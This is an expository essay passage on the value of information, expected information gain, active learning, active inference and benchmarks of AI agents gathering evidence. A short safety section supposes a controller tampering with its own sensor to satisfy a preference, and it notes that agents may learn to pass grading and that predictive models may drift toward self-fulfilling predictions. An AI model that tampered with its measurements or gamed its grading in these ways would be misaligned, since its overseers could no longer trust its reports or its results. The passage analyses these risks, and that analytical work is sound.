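Suppose a treatment is equally likely to bring a benefit of 10 or a harm of 6, while doing nothing brings 0. Treating without a test is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2 on average, so it is better than doing nothing. A perfect test would let a doctor treat only the patients who will benefit, which is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 on average. The test therefore adds at most 3, and the doctor should not use it if its drawbacks outweigh that gain.

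An imperfect test is worth less. If it gives the right answer 80 percent of the time for both kinds of patient, treatment after a good result is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8. After a bad result it is worth −2.8, so the doctor does nothing. Each result is equally likely, so deciding after the test is worth 3.4, and the test itself is worth 1.4. If the test is right only 60 percent of the time, treatment is still worth 0.4 after a bad result, so the doctor would treat in either case. The test is then worth nothing, although it provides some evidence. A test has to be right more than 62.5 percent of the time to change the decision.

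In this calculation, a free test can't have a negative value. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, which Schwarz explains in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Someone who decides before seeing the result must choose the same option whatever the result, so the best they can get is the highest average value of any single option. Someone who decides afterwards can choose the best option for each result, so they get the average of those best values. This average can't be lower, because they could always ignore the result and choose as they would have before.

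The theorem concerns expected value, so a misleading result can still cause a worse decision in a particular case. It applies only when getting the evidence takes no money or time and means missing no other opportunities, and when looking at the evidence doesn't change what the options are worth. The agent must also be sure that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the option with the highest expected value.

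Schwarz gives examples in which these conditions, or less obvious ones, fail. Reading a plot summary before choosing between a crime novel and a biography may spoil the novel, even though the summary is free and accurate. In another example, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would take without further information and put a dollar in it. If you trust the prediction, you can expect a dollar by just choosing. If you first read a note that is right 90 percent of the time about where the dollar is, you would follow the note and expect only 90 cents.

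Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, question another assumption, that an agent can tell exactly what evidence it has received. Imagine an unmarked clock with a hand in one of 60 positions. If the hand is at 53, you can tell from a glance only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so you would think the position is probably even when it is odd. If the position were even, you would think it is probably odd. Someone offers you a bet on odd and a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if you win. Without looking, you would decline both. After looking, you would buy the wrong one and lose 60 cents, so you should prefer not to look.

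One reply is that a glance should leave you most confident in the middle position. If you gave 53 a probability of 80 percent, you would choose the right bet. Ahmed and Salow respond that Good's theorem then depends on a debatable account of perception, which makes it less obvious than it seems. The problem matters less for a machine that can inspect its sensor's exact reading. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the theorem to evidence that shifts an agent's probabilities without making anything certain, so uncertain evidence alone does not break it.

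### Scoring a test in bits

The value of a test depends on the decision it will inform. In the puzzle with four objects, a player who only wants to turn the machine on can put all four objects on it. Every hypothesis predicts that this will work, so no test has any value to that player. A player who wants to find out how the machine works needs a different way to score tests.

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed scoring experiments by how much information they are expected to provide. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* presents this as the natural choice when the purpose is simply to learn about something. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

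H(h) = −Σ P(h) log₂ P(h)

Here the sum runs over the hypotheses. For 12 equally likely hypotheses, the entropy is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits. The expected information gain of a test t is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result e:

EIG(t) = H(h) − Σ P(e | t) × H(h | e, t)

Suppose the player puts A alone on the machine. The machine will light only if the rule is OR and A is one of the working objects, which is true under 3 of the 12 hypotheses. If it lights, 3 hypotheses remain and the player gains log₂(12/3) = 2 bits. If it stays dark, 9 remain and the gain is log₂(12/9), or about 0.415 bits. The expected gain is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415, or about 0.81 bits.

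| Objects on the machine | Hypotheses that predict light | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 of 12 | 0.81 bits |
| Two | 6 of 12 | 1 bit |
| Three | 9 of 12 | 0.81 bits |
| Four | 12 of 12 | 0 bits |

Testing two objects is the best first move because it is certain to rule out half the hypotheses. The player should then remove an object if the machine lights and add one if it stays dark. If A and B light the machine, six hypotheses remain. Testing A alone splits them evenly and gains another full bit, while testing C alone would gain 0.92 bits and adding C to A and B would gain none. If A and B leave the machine dark, a different six hypotheses remain. Adding C then gains a full bit, while testing C alone gains only 0.65.

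A test with two possible results gives at most one bit of information on average, so no strategy is guaranteed to identify one of 12 hypotheses in fewer than four tests. Choosing the test with the highest information gain at each step always identifies the right one within four. In the experiment by Samiei and colleagues, the people who got everything right under the AND rule used 11.2 tests on average, but they started with more hypotheses and learned of the two possible rules only after testing.

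In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) point out that adapting each test to earlier results usually works better than fixing the whole series in advance. But looking only one test ahead can still fail, as it did with the ship. Suppose the machine's wiring diagram is in a locked drawer. Fetching the key reveals nothing about the wiring, so a system that scores one step at a time would never fetch it. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) therefore also rewarded a language model for information it gained over several future questions.

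Expected information gain can be written in another way, which Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give alongside the first:

EIG(t) = H(e | t) − Σ P(h) × H(e | h, t)

Expected information gain is the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true hypothesis were known. In the original puzzle the second term is zero, because each hypothesis predicts a definite result. With the loose wire that fails one time in ten, testing two objects gives about 0.76 bits instead of 1. A lamp that flickers at random has a result entropy of 1 bit, but knowing the truth about the machine would not make the lamp more predictable, so watching it gives no information about the machine.

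A test that yields more information is not necessarily more useful for a decision. The medical test that was right 60 percent of the time yields 0.03 bits but does not help the doctor, and a test could yield many bits about something irrelevant to the treatment. Rainforth and colleagues note that the unknown quantity can be almost anything, including future predictions, so a designer can choose a score that measures information about whatever matters. Expected free energy, the score used in active inference, adds a term for preferred outcomes.

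### Choosing which examples to label

The same problem arises when a program learns to classify things. Photographs may be plentiful while expert labels are expensive, so an active learner chooses which unlabelled photographs the expert should label.

The simplest common method, uncertainty sampling, picks the photograph whose label is hardest for the current model to predict. Query by committee trains several models and picks a photograph on which they disagree. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) uses the second formula above, subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual models from the uncertainty of their average prediction. If the models are a fair sample from the posterior, the difference estimates the expected information gain about the model's parameters.

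Suppose two models give these probabilities that a photograph shows a cat.

| Photograph | Model 1 | Model 2 | Uncertainty of average | Votes | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 51% | 51% | 1.00 bits | Agree | 0 bits |
| Borderline | 51% | 49% | 1.00 bits | Split | 0.0003 bits |
| Disputed | 95% | 5% | 1.00 bits | Split | 0.71 bits |

Uncertainty sampling hardly distinguishes the three photographs. Counting a committee's votes would rule out the blurred one but would not separate the other two. BALD gives the disputed photograph a clearly higher score than the others, because at least one model is confidently wrong about it and a label would show which. A committee can also compare its members' probabilities. If it averages how far each member's prediction is from the group's average prediction, measured by KL divergence, it gets the same score as BALD.

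BALD can still waste labels, because it gives high scores to any label that is informative about the model's parameters, even parameters that have little effect on predictions for the photographs the model will be used on. Scoring labels by how informative they are about those future predictions avoids this.

### How many labels can a learner save?

Choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 blood samples ordered by the concentration of some substance, and the sick patients are those whose samples are above some unknown level. Diagnosing each patient is expensive. An active learner requests a diagnosis for the middle sample, which settles half of the samples, and then repeats the process on the other half. It needs at most 10 diagnoses to classify them all. In general, about log₂(n) labels are enough for n samples ordered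 this way.

A passive learner, which receives diagnoses for randomly chosen samples, needs many more of them than a learner that chooses its samples, because most random samples are far from the threshold and add nothing. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), the number of random diagnoses needed for an error rate of ε is at least proportional to 1/ε. An error rate of 1 percent takes on the order of 100 random diagnoses, while halving the range seven times achieves the same precision.

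Now suppose instead that the sick patients are those whose concentrations fall within a narrow band, which covers ten neighbouring samples somewhere in the list. Diagnosing a healthy patient far from the band doesn't show where the band is. Finding it by checking every tenth sample may take up to 100 diagnoses, whether the learner or someone else chooses the samples. The learner can then locate both edges with fewer than ten more diagnoses. Choosing which samples to diagnose therefore helps little until the learner has found the band.

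*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) cites a more optimistic but compatible result, a proof that active learning always needs fewer labels when the target error is small enough. In the example, if the learner has to locate the band's edges very precisely, the 100 diagnoses needed to find the band become a small part of the total. But the guarantee is of little use to a laboratory that can obtain only 50 diagnoses.

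Noise also reduces the saving. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) notes that the theoretical guarantees are weaker when labels are wrong or ambiguous. If the first diagnosis is wrong, the simple halving method searches the wrong half of the list and never recovers. A learner that uses Bayes' rule can recover by checking again, but each noisy label gives it less information. If 10 percent of diagnoses are wrong at random, each provides at most 0.53 bits, so finding the threshold reliably takes about 19 diagnoses instead of 10. If 40 percent are wrong, it takes more than 300.

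### When the score is misleading

All these scores depend on the model that computes them. Jhaveri and colleagues added a third rule, XOR, to some versions of their object machine. Under this rule, the machine lights when exactly one of the two working objects is on it. Suppose A and B work under XOR, but a system considers only AND and OR. It tests A and B together, then adds C, and the machine stays dark both times. Only three hypotheses remain, in which D and one other object work under AND. The system then tests A and D, the machine lights, and the system wrongly concludes that A and D work under AND.

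The system now assigns probability 1 to A and D being the working objects under the AND rule. It calculates that no further test would provide any information, so it stops. Testing A alone would have exposed the error, because the machine would have lit, but the system gives that test a score of zero. More careful calculation would not have helped, since the system followed Bayes' rule and chose one of the best available tests every time.

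One remedy is to check the model's predictions on new data even when the model is confident. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that does this while searching for equations that describe chemical reactions, blood sugar and nerve cells. When the current equations predict badly, a language model proposes new ones. In one chemistry example, this happened twice. The second time, after 15 experiments, a new equation sharply reduced the error.

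Errors in updating cause a similar problem. Filbry and colleagues point out that an agent calculates expected gain from its current beliefs, so misinterpreting one result affects which test it chooses next.

The examples an active learner chooses are also unrepresentative. Suppose 10 percent of someone's email is spam, and the filter asks about the messages it finds hardest to classify. Perhaps half of those are spam, so counting the labels would overstate how common spam is. The filter may also never ask about messages from a trusted friend, so it could miss that someone has taken over the friend's account. If a learner has a correct model and applies Bayes' rule, its own choices don't mislead it, because it based them only on data it already had. When the model may be wrong, it is safer to choose some of the examples at random. If each example has a known chance of being chosen, the learner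 can correct its estimates by giving more weight to those that were unlikely to be chosen.

An agent that seeks whatever it can't predict may watch random static on a television forever, because it can never predict the next picture. Uncertainty sampling has a similar weakness, since it may select a photograph too blurred to label. Expected information gain avoids this problem if the model can distinguish randomness from its own ignorance, but a neural network that has seen little of the static may not be able to.

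Even with a good model, the score can take a lot of computation. Comparing all 15 possible tests of the four-object machine under 12 hypotheses takes only 180 predictions. But when results can take any value, the standard method simulates many results and estimates the probability of each by averaging over many hypotheses. Rainforth and colleagues report that for most problems the expected squared error of this method falls no faster than inversely with the two-thirds power of the computation. Making the typical error ten times smaller therefore takes about 1,000 times as much computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average. Newer methods reduce the computation or do it in advance. Kriz and colleagues describe one, Deep Adaptive Design, that trains a network on simulated experiments so that it can later choose each test almost instantly.

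### How large are the gains in practice?

In Murphy's recent chemistry tests, the system had to find a formula for the speed of a reaction from seven quantities it could control, such as temperature and acidity. It started with three measurements and chose 22 more, looking for experiments on which its candidate formulas disagreed most. Across the tasks, it predicted the results of new experiments much better than rival methods did with the same number of measurements.

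Results after 15 measurements varied across three example reactions. Murphy counts an error below 0.05 as a pass. On a simple reaction, Murphy's system had an error of 0.002, compared with 0.011 for a rival that combines a language model with an automatic search for equations. On a more complicated reaction, Murphy's system passed with an error of 0.033, while the rival failed with 0.750. On the third, Murphy's system failed with 0.115, while the rival passed with 0.018.

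These comparisons do not show how much choosing the experiments well helped, because the two systems also fit their formulas in different ways. Murphy reports some evidence that the chosen experiments beat random ones in chemistry. In the nerve-cell tests, the model mattered a great deal. When two versions of the system received the same experimental data on one type of cell, the version whose equations allowed for randomness inside the cell had an error of 0.38, while the version that left it out had an error of 7.41.

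With image classifiers, the advantage over random choice has been less reliable. In 2022, Munjal and colleagues compared several active-learning methods under matched conditions and found inconsistent gains. When they trained the networks with strong safeguards against overfitting, choosing which images to label had little or no advantage over picking them at random.

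## What does active inference add?

Expected information gain ranks tests by how much an agent can expect to learn from them, while the value of information depends on a goal supplied separately. Active inference combines learning and goals in a single score. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed it as a theory of how brains perceive and act, and some engineers now build AI systems on it.

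Active inference starts from the biological fact that a living thing can survive only within a limited range of conditions (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2024, *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*). A fish out of water, for example, is in a state that fish are rarely in, and it will soon die if it stays there. Such states are called surprising, and according to the theory, living things learn and act in ways that avoid them.

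### Free energy

The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability of o under the system's generative model. A generative model describes how hidden states of the world produce observations. It consists of a prior p(x), which is the probability of each hidden state x, and a likelihood p(o | x), which is the probability of each observation o in that state.

Suppose a controller's model gives a probability of 0.9 that a greenhouse is warm and 0.8 that the thermometer is right. The thermometer reads cold. The model gave this reading a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the surprise is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35 nats (1.94 bits).

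Computing p(o) means adding up every possible hidden state, which is easy with two states but usually impossible in a realistic model. The theory therefore uses a quantity that is easier to compute, called variational free energy:

F = E_Q[ln Q(x) − ln p(o, x)] = KL[Q(x) ‖ p(x | o)] − ln p(o)

Here Q(x) is the system's current belief about the hidden state, E_Q is an average over that belief, and p(o, x) is the prior times the likelihood. The KL divergence measures how far the belief is from the exact posterior. It is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

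Perception lowers free energy by changing beliefs. If the controller's belief that the greenhouse is warm stays at 90 percent after the cold reading, its free energy is 1.47 nats. Updating by Bayes' rule lowers that belief to 69 percent and the free energy to 1.35 nats, which equals the surprise of the reading and is the lowest value any belief can give.

Action lowers free energy by changing the input. If the controller turns on the heater and the thermometer then reads warm, the surprise under the same prior is −ln 0.74, or 0.30 nats. The controller heats the greenhouse because its model's prior favors a warm greenhouse, so the prior works as a goal.

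### The T-maze

Free energy depends on an observation, so it can't directly score a plan whose results are still unknown. For plans, the theory uses expected free energy, which Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write in roughly this form:

G(π) = −E[KL(Q(x | o, π) ‖ Q(x | π))] − E[ln p̃(o)]

Here π is the plan, Q(x | π) is the system's belief about the hidden state under that plan, and Q(x | o, π) is its belief after observing o. The preferences are a separate probability distribution, p̃(o), which gives high probability to the observations the system should seek. E averages over the observations the system predicts under the plan. The first average is the expected information gain, and the second is the expected log-probability of the observations under p̃. Both have a minus sign because a lower score is better.

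The usual demonstration is a T-shaped maze. In the version Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues describe in *Active Inference* (2026), an agent has two moves. One arm, equally likely to be the left or the right, holds cheese, and the other gives a shock. A cue at the foot of the T shows which arm has the cheese. Suppose also that the agent has to stay in whichever arm it enters, as in *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021).

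Suppose the preferences make cheese 20 times as probable as a neutral outcome, such as standing at the junction or reading the cue, and a shock 1/400 as probable. With neutral outcomes set to zero, the log-preferences are about 3 for cheese and −6 for a shock. An agent in a randomly chosen arm can expect −1.5 per move.

| Plan | Expected information gain | Expected log-preference | Expected free energy |
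|---|---|---|---|
| Read the cue, then enter the arm with the cheese | 0.69 | 3 | −3.69 |
| Stay at the junction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter a random arm and stay there | 0.69 | −3 | 2.31 |

Reading the cue is the best plan. It shows which of two equally likely locations has the cheese, so it provides ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. Trying a random arm also reveals where the cheese is, so it provides the same amount. The difference of 6 nats between the two plans therefore comes entirely from the preferences. Reading the cue satisfies them better because the agent learns where the cheese is before it has to choose an arm.

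The information term matters more to an agent that looks only one move ahead. This agent scores the cue at −0.69, the junction at 0 and a random arm at 0.81, where lower is better, so it goes to the cue and then fetches the cheese. Without the information term, the cue and the junction would tie at zero, and the agent might never leave the junction. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) reports the same tie in simulations of an agent that lacked this term.

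### How it differs from curiosity alone and from reinforcement learning

An agent that maximized only information gain would be indifferent between reading the cue and risking a shock. Once it knew where the cheese was, it would also have no reason to get it.

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a numerical reward and the agent learns to collect as much of it as possible. If the rewards were 3 for cheese and −6 for a shock, an agent that planned both moves would read the cue too. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) notes that removing the information term from expected free energy leaves expected utility, which is what reinforcement learning maximises. Designers of reinforcement-learning systems often add a separate bonus for exploring, whereas the objective in active inference already includes an information term. Active inference also expresses preferences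 as probabilities, so preferences and information are measured in the same units.

Those shared units determine how much the agent will give up to learn something. Suppose it has one move left and can either eat the cheese or read a sign that says which of two equally likely songs is playing next door. If its model includes the song, reading the sign is worth 0.69 nats. The agent will read the sign unless its preferences make cheese at least twice as probable as a neutral outcome, even though the song doesn't affect anything it prefers. Setting the strength of the preferences therefore also sets how curious the agent is, much as setting an exploration bonus does.

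Millidge and colleagues describe active inference as working out which actions would have been most probable if the goals had been achieved. Taken literally, this approach can lead to bad decisions. Someone who became a millionaire overnight may well have bought a lottery ticket, but that is a poor reason to buy one. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) discusses this problem, called optimistic inference, in related methods that plan by assuming success. Expected free energy avoids it by averaging over a plan's likely results, including bad ones.

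### Does understanding require acting?

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr, Cisek, Clark and Friston use active inference to argue that today's generative AI lacks something essential to genuine understanding. An organism keeps testing its model of the world by acting, whereas an AI system trained on a fixed collection of text or images never had to do this.

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues make a newer version of the argument in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026). A child handles and breaks things before learning the word "fragile", so the word attaches to something the child already knows. Many robot models are built the other way round, starting with a language model and adding vision and movement. But they concede that nobody knows whether mostly passive training will reach a fundamental limit, and that active and passive learners may end up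 with similar representations of some things, such as space.

The concession is justified, because systems can get a lot of causal knowledge from records of other people's interventions. Such records also count against the claim in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Duraisamy, 2025) that static data cannot provide knowledge of what happens when someone perturbs a system. That paper uses "active inference" more loosely, for AI that tests hypotheses in simulations and experiments. The claim about genuine understanding is harder to assess, because it doesn't specify a task that a passively trained system would fail.

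Biology suggests a more specific difference. When an animal moves, its brain sends a copy of the command to its sensory systems, which cancel the expected sensory effects of the movement. This helps the animal distinguish the effects of its own actions from outside events. A language model's output becomes part of its input without any such signal. This resembles the mistake of the chatbot that treated its guess about cheeseburgers as evidence about the menu.

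### Language models and the missing loop

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) think the gap between language models and living things is smaller than this argument suggests. They treat training as perception, because the model changes to fit the text it receives. They treat its outputs as actions, because people publish them, follow the plans in them, feed them to other software and pick up ideas from them. Language models lacked a tight loop from those actions back to what they perceive. In 2023, a new generation of models came out about once a year, and little of what earlier models had caused reached its training data.

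Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close this loop because models that adapt quickly and act independently are commercially useful. This could happen if a new model learned from web pages that an earlier one wrote, if developers fine-tuned a model on its conversations with users, or if a model kept learning while in use. The researchers predicted that a tighter loop would give models more self-awareness and a drive to change the world to fit their predictions, even if no developer intended it.

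For example, suppose a model describes an obscure film as a cult classic. Readers repeat this, and some go to see the film. The next model's training data then contain more text calling it a cult classic, so training strengthens the prediction that helped produce the text. Over many generations of models, self-fulfilling predictions could become more common without anyone rewarding them.

This mechanism is possible, but Kulveit and colleagues offer no experiment showing such a drive. In ordinary training, the text is already fixed when the model predicts it, so the model is not rewarded for influencing it. The effect would have to build up from one generation of models to the next, or through continuous learning. Coding and research agents now act and read the results many times within a single task, which partly closes the loop between action and perception. But developers usually reward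 these agents for completing tasks, so training favors learning to pass the grading over learning to make their predictions come true.

### Does curiosity follow from free energy?

The usual argument for expected free energy is that a system that minimises free energy should also choose plans that will minimise it in the future. Millidge and colleagues tested this by applying variational free energy to a future moment and averaging over what the system might observe. The result was higher than expected free energy by the expected information gain, so it no longer rewarded curiosity. In the T-maze, an agent looking one move ahead would score the cue at 0 instead of −0.69, and would have no reason to prefer it to the junction. Written another way, the same quantity penalises information gain, and their paper concludes that an agent minimising it would explore as little as possible.

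They proposed a different starting point, which is to choose the plan whose predicted future is closest to the desired one. This gives the same information term as expected free energy. Nuijten and colleagues recently found a way to keep the original starting point. They add "epistemic priors" to the generative model. These priors favour, among other things, states that produce clear observations and outcomes from which the agent can learn how the world works. Minimising variational free energy then minimises expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs, so one procedure can handle both perception and planning. The curiosity comes from the added priors, so this result does not show that every system that minimises free energy must be curious.

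The information term can also go wrong in practice. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) found that this term can be negative in the formula that has most influenced versions of active inference built with neural networks, although a true expected information gain is never negative. The formula compares beliefs that may come from inconsistent models, so an agent using it may avoid observations it could learn from.

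### Dark rooms and testability

One objection to the idea that living things avoid surprise is that they should then find a dark, silent room and stay there. The usual reply is that surprise depends on the creature's own model. A fish expects water, and a hungry animal expects to eat, so it would find starving in a predictable room very surprising.

This reply works only if some expectations change very little with experience. Each cold reading is surprising to the greenhouse controller because, under its model, the greenhouse is probably warm. If it revised that prior after every reading, it would come to expect cold and leave the heater off. The theory therefore represents innate drives as very firm priors. Curiosity can also lead an agent to leave the room, but Millidge and colleagues showed that curiosity does not follow from free energy alone.

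Critics also call the theory unfalsifiable, because someone could explain any behaviour by choosing suitable priors. Wilson and colleagues come close to accepting this when they write that unexpected behaviour in an active inference agent stems from its beliefs, preferences or assumptions, and never from its decision mechanism. Pezzulo and colleagues reply that each specific generative model is a testable hypothesis. One model describes a person who remembers where a target appeared, waits, and then looks there. If people's eyes moved differently, that model would be wrong, but the general principle would survive.

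There is also a dispute about the physics behind the principle. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept one detailed critique as accurate but deny that it undermines the principle. Engineers don't need to settle this dispute, because they can build an agent that uses the score and test how well it performs.

### How well do the systems work?

Until recently, active inference systems mostly handled small tasks, using models that people had designed for each one. *AXIOM* (2025), from a team that includes researchers at the company VERSES, describes a more general system that learns simple video games from their pixels. The system divides each picture into objects and describes their movements with a shared set of simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing. It also learns which pattern and what reward will follow when objects meet. When nothing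 in the model explains an observation well enough, the system adds a new component, and it regularly merges redundant ones. It chooses actions by predicting their results and scoring those results for reward and information.

The researchers compared it with two reinforcement-learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games they designed, allowing 10,000 steps per game. DreamerV3, the system that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, trains inside a world model, while BBF has none. The table shows the average total reward over ten runs.

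| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

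AXIOM beat both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games and tied with the better of them in two. In Cross and Drive, the paper's own results show AXIOM behind both, although the paper says it did at least as well in every game. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It updated its model in 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF, but then spent at least 250 milliseconds planning, which BBF does not do.

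AXIOM's average reward was higher without the information term in eight of the ten games, so curiosity does not explain these results. Several of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers explain that the term sometimes drew the agent towards informative states that lowered its reward. Removing the step that merges components reduced the reward far more in some games, from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. AXIOM's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from its built-in assumptions about objects, which suit these games well. The researchers leave Atari games and Minecraft, where such assumptions are harder to specify, to future work.

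Nuijten and colleagues tested their method on two small mazes and on DoorKey, a grid world in which an agent has to find a key and open a door. They say that earlier active inference methods that store their models as tables cannot handle the eight-by-eight version of DoorKey. In a maze where moves had uncertain results, their method did better when it chose each move according to the state it had reached than when it fixed the whole sequence in advance. These are useful advances for the theory, but the test tasks are far from the software projects and web searches that language-model agents already handle.

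### Are such agents safer?

Wilson and colleagues argue that active inference makes an agent easier to understand and govern. To work out why the T-maze agent went to the cue, an inspector could look up where it thought the cheese was, how sure it was and how strongly it preferred cheese to a shock. Wilson and colleagues expect external restrictions to become less effective as agents get better at resolving uncertainty, so they want people to control agents by setting what the agents prefer.

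Empowerment measures agency by how much an agent's choice of action can determine what it will observe. Before an agent in a T-maze reads the cue that shows where the cheese is, left and right each offer an even chance of cheese, so its choice doesn't affect the outcome it expects. After reading the cue, it can choose the outcome, so it has one bit of empowerment. Information therefore makes an agent better at getting what it prefers, which also makes mistakes in its preferences more serious.

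AXIOM shows that such a model can be readable, at least on a small scale. Researchers could display where on the screen it expected rewards and penalties, and could tell it in advance that objects might change colour. But they had chosen to build its model from objects with positions, colours and shapes. The variables that a large neural network learned for itself would have no such labels, even if the network's preferences and uncertainty were explicit. An agent can also only be uncertain about possibilities that its model includes, so the system whose model left out the XOR rule was completely confident in the wrong answer.

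Preferences can be readable and still lead to the wrong behaviour. If the greenhouse controller prefers warm readings, it can satisfy that preference equally well by heating the greenhouse or by holding a match under the thermometer. Nuijten and colleagues attach preferences to hidden states, so the preference is satisfied only when the controller infers that the greenhouse itself is warm. This removes the incentive to tamper with the thermometer, provided the controller's model represents how a match affects the reading.

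Using predictions as goals also creates a risk that an agent will try to bring about whatever it has learned to expect. If the controller learned from last summer's records that the greenhouse is usually warm, it would turn on the heater in winter even when the owner wanted the plants to stay cool. This is a small version of the drive that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Millidge and colleagues' alternative avoids it by using an accurate model for forecasts and a separate copy, biased towards the goals, for choosing plans. The summer records would then affect the controller's forecasts but not its goals.

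## How well do current AI agents gather their own evidence?

Most current AI agents are language models that write their next question or experiment without calculating expected information gain or expected free energy. Researchers test how well this works by hiding something, such as a word, a disease or a causal mechanism, and counting how often the agent finds it within a limited number of questions or tests. Success rates range from nearly 100 percent to almost zero, depending on the model and how much of the investigation it has to plan itself.

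### Asking for missing facts

In the easiest tasks, the agent lacks a single fact. For example, someone might ask how long a 120-kilometre drive will take without giving the speed, so the agent needs to ask for it. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests models on problems that each lack one fact. Models did well at picking the right question in school mathematics, but were right only 40 to 50 percent of the time on logic and planning problems. They often failed even when they could solve the same problem with the missing fact filled in. Much stronger models have come out since.

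The game of 20 Questions is harder because each question should depend on the earlier answers. In *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), one language model answered questions about a hidden animal, celebrity or thing while another tried to identify it. When simply prompted to ask informative questions, GPT-4o identified 45 of 100 animals.

They then added a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that controls when to call the model and how to use its outputs. The scaffold has the model list possible targets, checks each one against every answer so far, and discards those that don't fit. It gives the rest equal probabilities. The model then proposes several questions, and the scaffold reads off the probability the model assigns to each answer for each remaining target. It uses these probabilities to calculate each question's expected information gain, then asks the question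 with the highest gain.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player already knows that the target is a man born in the twentieth century. The figures are in bits.

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the man were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
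| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Was he born in the nineteenth century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The player can't predict the answer about metal, but knowing who the man is would barely help, so the question reveals almost nothing about him.

With the scaffold, GPT-4o identified 93 of the 100 animals. Choudhury and colleagues report an average gain of 37.4 percentage points over plain prompting. Most of GPT-4o's benefit on animals came from checking against earlier answers to track what they had ruled out. Without this check, it found only 25. It found 70 when it kept the check but chose whichever question it judged most informative.

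The scaffold also helped models recommend films to 200 simulated users after asking five multiple-choice questions. A simpler version, which chose the question with the least predictable answer, did no better than plain prompting on this task. The models in these tests, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old, and the answers came from other language models, which may be more consistent than people.

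### Diagnosis and unfamiliar games

Doctors also have to choose which questions to ask, and their tests cost money. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2026) turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. A physician or an AI system starts with a short summary of the case, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, reveals a finding only when asked for it. The researchers score the final diagnosis and add up the cost of the visits and tests.

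Microsoft's system for this task, MAI-DxO, has a language model simulate a panel of physicians who propose likely diagnoses and decide which tests to order. A study of the system appeared in *Science* in October 2026, and Microsoft AI gave the main results that month in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist physicians who could use reference materials correctly diagnosed 36 percent. The study also included more typical emergency cases, on which the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent. A 2025 version of the study had reported a larger lead on the journal cases, with the system about four times as accurate as experienced physicians.

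These scores reflect both medical knowledge and skill at choosing tests. A system that knew more rare diseases could outscore a physician while ordering the same tests. Such knowledge helps with the journal's cases, and a generalist would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist. The simulation also leaves out much of what makes gathering evidence hard in a clinic, such as examining a patient in pain or getting a clear answer from a confused one.

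Prior knowledge helps less in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to act to discover the rules and the goal. At launch, people could solve every game, while leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard set-up. Astra's two scores suggest that the result can depend a good deal on how a test connects a model to the games.

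### Finding out what causes what

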